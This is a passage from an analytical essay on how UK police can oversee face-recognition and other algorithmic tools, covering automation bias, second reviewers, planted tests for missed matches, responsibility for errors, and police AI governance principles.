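Of the 41 policies Green surveyed, 20 cover "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of those seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to overrule the software, understand it and consider all the relevant information. Green argues that each of these is either hard to achieve or does little good. People often overrule correct advice and accept wrong advice, and explanations can increase their trust in a wrong answer. Automation bias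 persists even when people know they should check. Green cites the London trials as an example, in which officers judged matches correct about three times as often as they were.

Staff are also poorly matched to the job of oversight. Agencies usually buy an algorithm because it performs better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Carragher and Hancock's participants were in this position, and even with the software's help they did worse than good software alone.

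Green's second objection is that a human check can lead legislators to approve bad software they would otherwise reject, because they expect someone to catch its errors. When nobody does, the blame falls on the operator. After Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit, the three companies behind the search system blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the people who chose such a system more responsible than the detective who used it.

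Green finds the same evasion in *State v. Loomis*, a case about software that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the software's scores when sentencing, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the scores. Green points out that the scores are useful only if they are allowed to change sentences, in which case they need to be reliable in their own right.

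Green's argument is strong against vague promises of human review, but much of its evidence comes from predictions that reviewers cannot check, such as whether a defendant awaiting sentence will offend again. A detective, however, can check a face match by finding out where the suspect was at the time of the crime. The match can also change whom police investigate without deciding whom they arrest.

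### Evidence before adoption

Green proposes that the agency should have to justify the software in a written report before using it. The agency would first explain why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the software became. For other uses, the agency should give the software a smaller role the more the decision depends on human discretion and the less trustworthy the algorithm is.

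The agency would then have to show that people can oversee the software. Researchers would start with quick, cheap experiments on members of the public and use the results to design tests with the staff who will do the job. If staff did not make better decisions with the software, the agency could not adopt it. An elected body or the public would have to approve the report, as the city council does for surveillance technology in Cambridge, Massachusetts. After adoption, the agency would keep tracking how staff respond to the software, including when they overrule it.

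For a British face search, Green's proposal would mean giving operators realistic candidate lists for which the researchers know the right answers. The Home Office could no longer rely on operators having had training. The same experiment could also count silent omissions, although Green did not design his proposal specifically for them. Researchers could include searches in which the software had left out a culprit who was in the database, and record whether operators tried again or closed the case.

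Assessing a tool before adopting it can affect what police do. Merseyside Police have avoided using face recognition because of concern about roughly 300,000 custody photographs that they should already have deleted, according to Biometric Update. The figure comes from a data protection assessment of a proposed phone app for identifying people on the street. The assessment covered the legality of the photographs and did not test the operators, but it raised the problem before officers started searching.

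Green's approach would be slow and expensive, especially for small forces, and each major software update might require new tests. The delay could harm victims if it kept police from using a helpful tool. A national body could reduce the cost by testing each product once with operators from several forces, leaving local forces to check their own cameras and procedures.

Green supports a ban on police face recognition, so evidence of accuracy would not satisfy him there. He thinks a more accurate system could make surveillance more powerful, and better human oversight would make that surveillance harder to oppose. Someone who thinks police should have the technology under strict limits can still accept his demand for evidence.

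### What reviewers can still do

Green does not want algorithms to act alone. He cites an evaluation of child welfare software in which staff overruled many of the software's errors. He also thinks oversight could improve, for example if people made a preliminary decision before seeing the computer's suggestion. The Dutch fingerprint procedure follows a similar principle.

When police use a candidate list, someone has to reject the false matches, and reviewers do catch some of the software's errors. The three people who looked at Taki Allen's picture in Baltimore County cancelled the gun alert within two minutes, and the third investigator in Robert Williams's case saw that the evidence was poor.

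People can also use information that the software does not have. The police would have needed no skill at comparing faces to ask what connected Alvi Choudhury with a burglary in Milton Keynes.

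## Which organisational measures address which failure

Detectives can expose a wrong match by asking where the suspect was at the time of the crime, but this doesn't help them find a culprit the software left out. Police forces therefore need different measures for the two failures. The table compares ten measures that forces already use or that researchers and regulators have proposed.

| Measure | Failure it can catch | Evidence | Main cost |
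|---|---|---|---|
| Corroboration before an arrest | Wrong matches, including close lookalikes | Would probably have prevented several known wrongful arrests; no controlled test | Detectives' time, and delay when the suspect is guilty |
| Blind second review | Wrong matches; also a right image that the first reviewer rejected, if the second sees the whole list | Dutch fingerprint examiners use it, but no error rates from before and after | At least one more review per match |
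| Training | Mistakes about what a match means | Inspectors found gaps in knowledge; experiments suggest little effect on automation bias | Staff time, again whenever the tool changes |
| Hidden scores and shuffled lists | Wrong matches that look convincing because of a high score or rank | Mixed results on order; no test of the two together | Slower review, because the ranking is useful |
| Written reasons | Wrong matches, and cases closed too soon after a blank result | Mostly argument | Minutes per decision |
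| Logging | Neither by itself, but auditors need logs to trace both | Lawyers have reconstructed wrongful arrests from police records | Storage, and some loss of privacy |
| Artificial test images | Reviewers' errors of both kinds | Routine at airports; little published police evidence | Reviewers' time and a stock of realistic images |
| Elusion tests | Silent omissions by filters | Lawyers use them on documents; small samples leave wide margins | Hours for each device or batch of footage |
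| Planted tests | Silent omissions by live systems and database searches | Two tests of Corsight's software found 89% and 51% of the volunteers | Volunteers, staff and street time |
| Power to suspend a tool | Either failure, once somebody has measured it | Essex Police paused after a study found possible bias | Lost leads while the tool is off |

Most of these measures start with a result the software has returned. To find a silent omission, police need either a target they already know is in the images or a sample of what the software did not return.

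Corroboration is the best protection against a close lookalike, because a phone record is no more likely to fit a lookalike than any other innocent person. Prior convictions are weaker corroboration than they seem. A custody database consists of people police have arrested before, so a search for a burglar will often return people who have burglary convictions but are innocent of the burglary under investigation. Kimberlee Williams had convictions for cheque fraud, which may have made the match to a cheque fraudster look more convincing than it was. A corroboration rule like Detroit's works best if it requires evidence about the crime under investigation rather than the suspect's past.

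### What a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each accept 20% of false matches and judge independently, 4% of false matches pass both. If the second reviewer sees the first's verdict and accepts 70% of the false matches the first accepted, 14% pass both.

A force that requires both reviewers to agree also loses some true matches. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of true matches, both will accept only 81% of them. The force could instead call in a third reviewer when the first two disagree and follow the majority. The next table applies these rates to 200 false matches and 100 true ones.

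| Arrangement | False matches accepted | True matches accepted | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 | 90 | 300 |
| Second reviewer sees the first's verdict and checks only accepted matches | 28 | 90 at most | 430 |
| Two blind reviewers, who must agree | 8 | 81 | 600 |
| Two blind reviewers, with a third if they disagree | 21 | 97 | 682 |

With one reviewer, 31% of the accepted matches are false. With two blind reviewers who must agree, the share falls to 9%, but they miss nine more true matches. The majority rule keeps more true matches than a single reviewer does and halves the number of false ones. It might suit searching for leads, while the agreement rule suits a match that could lead to an arrest.

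Real reviewers will do worse than this, because some lookalikes fool nearly everyone. Suppose each reviewer accepts 90% of the closest tenth of false matches and 12% of the rest. Each still accepts about 20% overall, but more than 9% of false matches pass both reviewers, even though neither knows what the other decided.

People may also check less carefully when they know someone else will check too. Psychologists call this social loafing, and Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the presence of a computer alone can have the same effect. If a second review makes the first reviewer less careful, the 20% in the example is too low.

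Neither reviewer can restore a result that the software left out. If the software had left the culprit off the list in another 50 searches, none of those 50 culprits would be found under any of the four arrangements.

### Artificial test images

Airports measure how well their screeners search by inserting pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of real bags. The screener sees what looks like an ordinary bag with a weapon in it. If the screener reports the weapon, the computer tells them it was artificial and records a success. If the screener clears the bag, the computer records a miss. This gives supervisors a detection rate from ordinary shifts.

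The inserted images may also keep screeners alert, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. But a good score shows only that a screener can find images like those in the test library. A screener who has learned to recognise the inserted images may still miss a real pistol at an odd angle.

A police force could build a similar test for candidate lists, using photographs of volunteers taken years apart. Half the lists would include the volunteer from the probe image, and the rest would contain only lookalikes, so that an operator who always picked somebody would not score well. The computer would have to show that the search was a test before the operator sent a name to an investigator, or detectives might visit a volunteer about a crime that never happened.

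Testing operators is harder for police than for airports because police run fewer searches. An airport screener sees hundreds of bags in a shift, while several British forces make fewer than a thousand face searches a year. If five operators shared a thousand searches and 5% of them were tests, each operator would see ten tests a year. An operator who got eight right could have a true success rate from about 44% to 97%. At the same success rate, the whole team's 50 tests would narrow the range to roughly 66% to 90%, so a small force could assess its procedure but not its individual operators.

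The same method could test officers who review footage, if the force placed an artificial clip among the search results. To test whether the software misses relevant clips, the force would instead have to add the clip to the recordings before the software searched them.

### Why training alone may fail

Training can correct errors that come from ignorance. Many of the database users in the Home Office's survey did not know that a face match is not legal evidence of identification, and a short course could teach them this.

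Other errors persist after the user knows the rule. Alberdi and colleagues point out that it can be rational for an operator to rely on the absence of a mark. If a detection program marks most targets, an unmarked image probably contains none, and operators see this confirmed every day. A trainer who tells officers to search every unmarked image as thoroughly as a marked one is asking them to ignore a correct inference and spend time they may not have. Officers can learn in training that the program misses some targets, but not which images contain them.

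Karanasios (2026), in *Will AI tools make better police officers?*, recommends training officers to question a computer's output regularly, and says they need to trust and mistrust its recommendations at the same time. This is a fair description of good judgement, but it is hard to turn into an instruction. An officer who distrusts every match equally will also reject correct ones, much as participants in the face-matching experiments overruled software that was right far more often than they were.

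The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* (2025), guidance for forces that have adopted an AI tool, suggests building reminders into the software, such as a disclaimer that its answers may be unreliable or incomplete. Users will probably stop reading a disclaimer that appears beside every answer, because it does not show which answers are wrong. A warning specific to the search would be more useful, such as one stating that the probe image is below the recommended resolution.

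Results from planted tests would make better training material than a general warning, because they tell operators how much a blank result is worth.

### Making users state their reasons

Designers can also slow the user down at the point where a mistake would do harm. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) calls this epistemic friction and discusses two forms. A reflection machine is a program that questions users about their decision instead of giving them an answer. A defeater is a reason that would undermine a conclusion, such as an alibi. Both are meant to make the user look for evidence against the computer's output.

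The article distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people never consult easily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know of the evidence and follow the computer anyway. The two call for different remedies. Jacksonville investigators could have called Jalil Richardson's employer and learned that he was at work, and a form with a question about where the suspect was at the time might have prompted the call. In Robert Dillon's case, according to the ACLU, the investigator already knew that Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and denied ever having visited the town. On a form, he would only have written down what he had already dismissed. Stopping him would have taken a supervisor who read the answers and could refuse the warrant request.

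For a face match, the software could require three short answers before an officer can request an arrest:

- Which features differ between the two photographs?
- What evidence links this person to the crime, apart from the resemblance?
- What would show that this is the wrong person, and who has checked?

A blank result calls for different questions from a match, because there is no candidate face to examine. Before closing the case, an officer could record whether a better image exists, whether anyone tried a lower match threshold and which lines of inquiry remain. This might stop the officer from treating a blank as proof that the culprit has no record, although it would not reveal a match that the tool had missed.

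Another form of friction is to have users record a provisional decision before they see the computer's answer, much as the Dutch examiners lock their analysis of an unknown fingerprint. The software could withhold the similarity score until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, then reveal it and keep it in the file for the defence. This would prevent a figure like Dillon's "93% match" from shaping the reviewer's first impression.

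Alberdi and colleagues warn that such a procedure can backfire. If readers of mammograms miss cancers because they are short of time, an extra step leaves them less time to search. The step also doesn't help if readers have become less cautious and provisionally decide against a recall in doubtful cases because they are waiting to see the program's marks. Written reasons also tend to become stock phrases over time. A supervisor who reads "compared images, satisfied as to likeness" in 50 consecutive files can't tell whether the officers compared the images carefully.

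### Who answers for an error

All these measures require more of the person at the screen. Adensamer and Klausner (2021) argue in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* that organisations should not hold that person responsible for anything he or she cannot know or decide.

Adensamer and Klausner point out that managers or governments choose the software that officers have to use. Managers then expect quicker decisions and still hold the officers responsible, whether or not the officers have had the training and documents to understand the system. An officer who can neither refuse to use the software nor test it cannot fairly be held responsible if it discriminates. They therefore conclude that "responsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making", and that the rest belongs to those who introduced the system, developed it and checked its quality. They call it a "responsibility vacuum"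 when it is unclear which of these people is responsible.

The argument is stronger when many officials use the same system. Adensamer and Klausner contrast the "retail bias" of one official with the "wholesale bias" of a system that everyone must use. In their example, a prejudiced caseworker who sees 12 people a day affects about 3,000 a year, while a biased program that 300 caseworkers share affects up to 900,000. Setting the threshold for Britain's national face search is a wholesale decision in this sense. A careful operator in one force can reject the wrong faces on her own screen, but she cannot change how often the software returns them to other operators.

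Adensamer and Klausner acknowledge that the principle could give officers an excuse, since it is already difficult to discipline police officers for discrimination and a computer gives them something else to blame. But the principle also holds officers responsible for omitting what they knew and were free to disclose. If the ACLU's account of the Dillon case is right, the investigator knew about the long distance and the denial and was free to tell the judge, so he is responsible for leaving them out. Whether he should have known that 93% was not a probability depends on what his force and the agency that ran the search had told him.

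Adensamer and Klausner write about discrimination, but their principle applies even more clearly to silent omissions. An officer who receives a blank result cannot discover that the culprit was in the database. The force and the supplier can both find out how often this happens by testing the system. The officer remains responsible for what he does next, including whether he writes "suspect has no record" when he knows only that the search found nobody.

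British guidance divides responsibility in a similar way. The College of Policing makes chief constables accountable for the technologies they buy and authorise, while officers keep their own duties under the law and the Code of Ethics and must judge when to depart from the AI's recommendations. This is fair only if officers have the time and information to judge. The police inspectorate found that seven forces had not appointed anyone to audit their face searches, an organisational failure that operators could not have corrected by checking photographs more carefully.

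### Records and the power to stop

Anyone who wants to contest a match needs a record of it. Adensamer and Klausner found a case in which privacy rules work against the person they protect. The regulation for the EU's Entry/Exit System, which holds travellers' fingerprints, does not provide for storing the result when border officials compare someone's prints with the database. Data protection law gives people a right to correct false data about themselves, but they cannot use it to correct a false match that was never stored.

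Police logs should record the result of each search and what later evidence showed about it. Without that later evidence, nobody can check how many of the force's matches were right. To catch omissions, forces would also need to log searches that return no match, with the probe image, threshold and software version, so that they can repeat those searches when the software improves.

Outsiders can use such records too. In *A Sociotechnical Audit*, Radiya-Dixit (2022) set out questions for people independent of the police to ask, and applied them to three British trials of face recognition. None of the trials had a reliable human check or clear redress for people harmed by a mistake. She notes that such an audit is limited by the information available, and that a good score does not settle whether police should use the technology.

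Recording failures is of little use unless someone has to act on them. The College of Policing advises forces to set limits in advance and, if a tool breaches them, to review, retest and retrain it and refer it back to the ethics committee. It also advises forces to retest tools at regular intervals, watch for supplier upgrades that could change performance, and plan for stopping a tool, including the effect on other systems that depend on it.

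The guidance lets each force set its own limits, and the measure a force chooses could determine whether it ever stops using a tool. Essex Police counted four false alerts in 354 in the year before they paused their cameras, so no reasonable limit on false alerts would have stopped the deployments. They paused because of a study, separate from the daily records, that used actors whom the system should have recognised. A force that wants to stop a tool for missing too many people has to schedule planted tests and decide beforehand what result would be unacceptable.

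It also matters who can stop the use of a system. According to the College of Policing's *Governance*, independent scrutiny is vital but only advisory, and the chief constable still decides whether to deploy. This keeps responsibility in one place, but it also means that the person who bought a system decides whether to admit that it has failed, unless Parliament gives the proposed national watchdog the power to intervene.

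### The police covenant and the checklist

On 28 September 2023, all members of Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council endorsed the principles in its *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Policing* (2023). Everyone who develops or uses AI in policing must give these principles "due regard", which means a force must consider them but can depart from them. UKAuthority's *Police adviser publishes principles for use of AI* reports that chief constables and police and crime commissioners, supported by ethics committees, are responsible for upholding them.

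The council's AI strategy later extended the principles to eight. techUK's *Demystifying the adoption of AI in police forces across England & Wales* (2025) summarises them as accountability, robustness, transparency, evidence, explainability, responsibility, lawfulness and value for money. Under these principles, a single trained person must answer for each tool and its outputs, which in principle fills the responsibility vacuum. Academics should test a tool rigorously before police deploy it, and forces should state their intentions beforehand so that they can track the results. None of the eight, as techUK summarises them, mentions results that the software leaves out.

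The covenant's principles include "maximum transparency by default", according to CENTRIC's *Guidance for Implementing AI Accountability in Policing* (2025). Yet the Information Commissioner's Office learned of bias in the national face search more than a year after police chiefs did. The chiefs also restored the looser threshold without knowing how many of the lost matches were correct, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to follow evidence.

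A case that did not involve image recognition suggests that principles have little effect on habits. Karanasios describes how West Midlands Police relied on false information from Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, when they stopped Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters from attending a football match in Birmingham in November 2025. The information included an earlier match against West Ham that never took place. Senior officers repeated this to MPs, although checking a fixture list would have exposed the error. Karanasios supports the covenant's principle that AI should assist human judgement, but warns that it can backfire when officers treat a recommendation as objective truth.

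techUK, which represents technology companies, counts the covenant among the "strong governance frameworks" that police already have. The inspectorate's finding a year later that only 12 of 43 forces could show they had met the audit requirement for face searches is a reason to judge the frameworks by what forces do with them.

The responsible AI checklist is more practical. PROBabLE Futures, a university research project, developed it with the police chiefs. A force answers questions about its problem, the proposed tool and the risks, then discusses the answers with its ethics committee. The questions cover whether the tool is technically valid, whether it supports accurate decisions, and whether its use is lawful and proportionate. A force may conclude that it does not need AI. Bland writes in *Beyond Responsible AI*, an essay for the Society of Evidence Based Policing, that forces increasingly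 have to complete the checklist to get funding.

Bland approves of the checklist but points out that it covers only the decision to switch a tool on. A tool can be accurate, lawful and unbiased without solving the problem police bought it for. He proposes that forces report the effects of each tool in a common format, including the version they tested, what they compared it with, how people's judgement interacted with it and what failed. For live face recognition, he wants to know how many people police identified whom they would otherwise have missed. These reports would be useful for finding silent omissions if they also included how many known targets the tool failed to find.

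Lawal, Kotsoglou and colleagues, who developed the checklist, have doubts about human oversight. For *The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement*, they interviewed people from policing, the law, government and industry. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026) reports that they identified 70 tools in use, on trial or in development, and found that the "human in the loop" often exists in name only. Errors can also grow when one system feeds another. If a filter selects the footage from which an officer takes a face to search for in a database, anyone the filter skips will not be searched for, however good the face-search algorithm is.

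### The time that checks take

Police buy these tools largely to save time, so they may object that thorough checks would use up the savings. How far that is true depends on the tool. In the Home Office's kidnapping case, watching a random five hours of the footage that the software set aside would raise the total time from three hours to eight, still a tiny fraction of what a manual review would take.

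Face searches save less time per case, but the checks are also shorter. If each of the 300,000 or so requests a year to the national database needed another ten minutes of review, the extra work would take 50,000 hours, or about 30 full-time staff across the country. A force with 25,000 requests would need two or three of those staff. Finding corroborating evidence takes longer, but only the few matches that might lead to an arrest need it, and detectives should be looking for it anyway.

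The objection is strongest for live alerts. A wanted person can disappear while a second reviewer looks at the pictures, and a school cannot wait for three people to judge whether an object is a gun. In these cases a force has to do most of the checking in advance, with staged events and planted volunteers, and accept that checks of live alerts will be quick and fallible.

Checks also fail when managers cut the staff time needed to do them. If a force cuts posts because a tool saves 1,000 hours, but the checks need 200, the remaining staff will skip or rush them. Bland notes that work on the benefits of police AI counts officer hours released, and that a tool can save time while weakening decisions. A force could protect time for checks by subtracting those hours before it announces the saving, and by reporting each year how many of them staff actually spent on checks.
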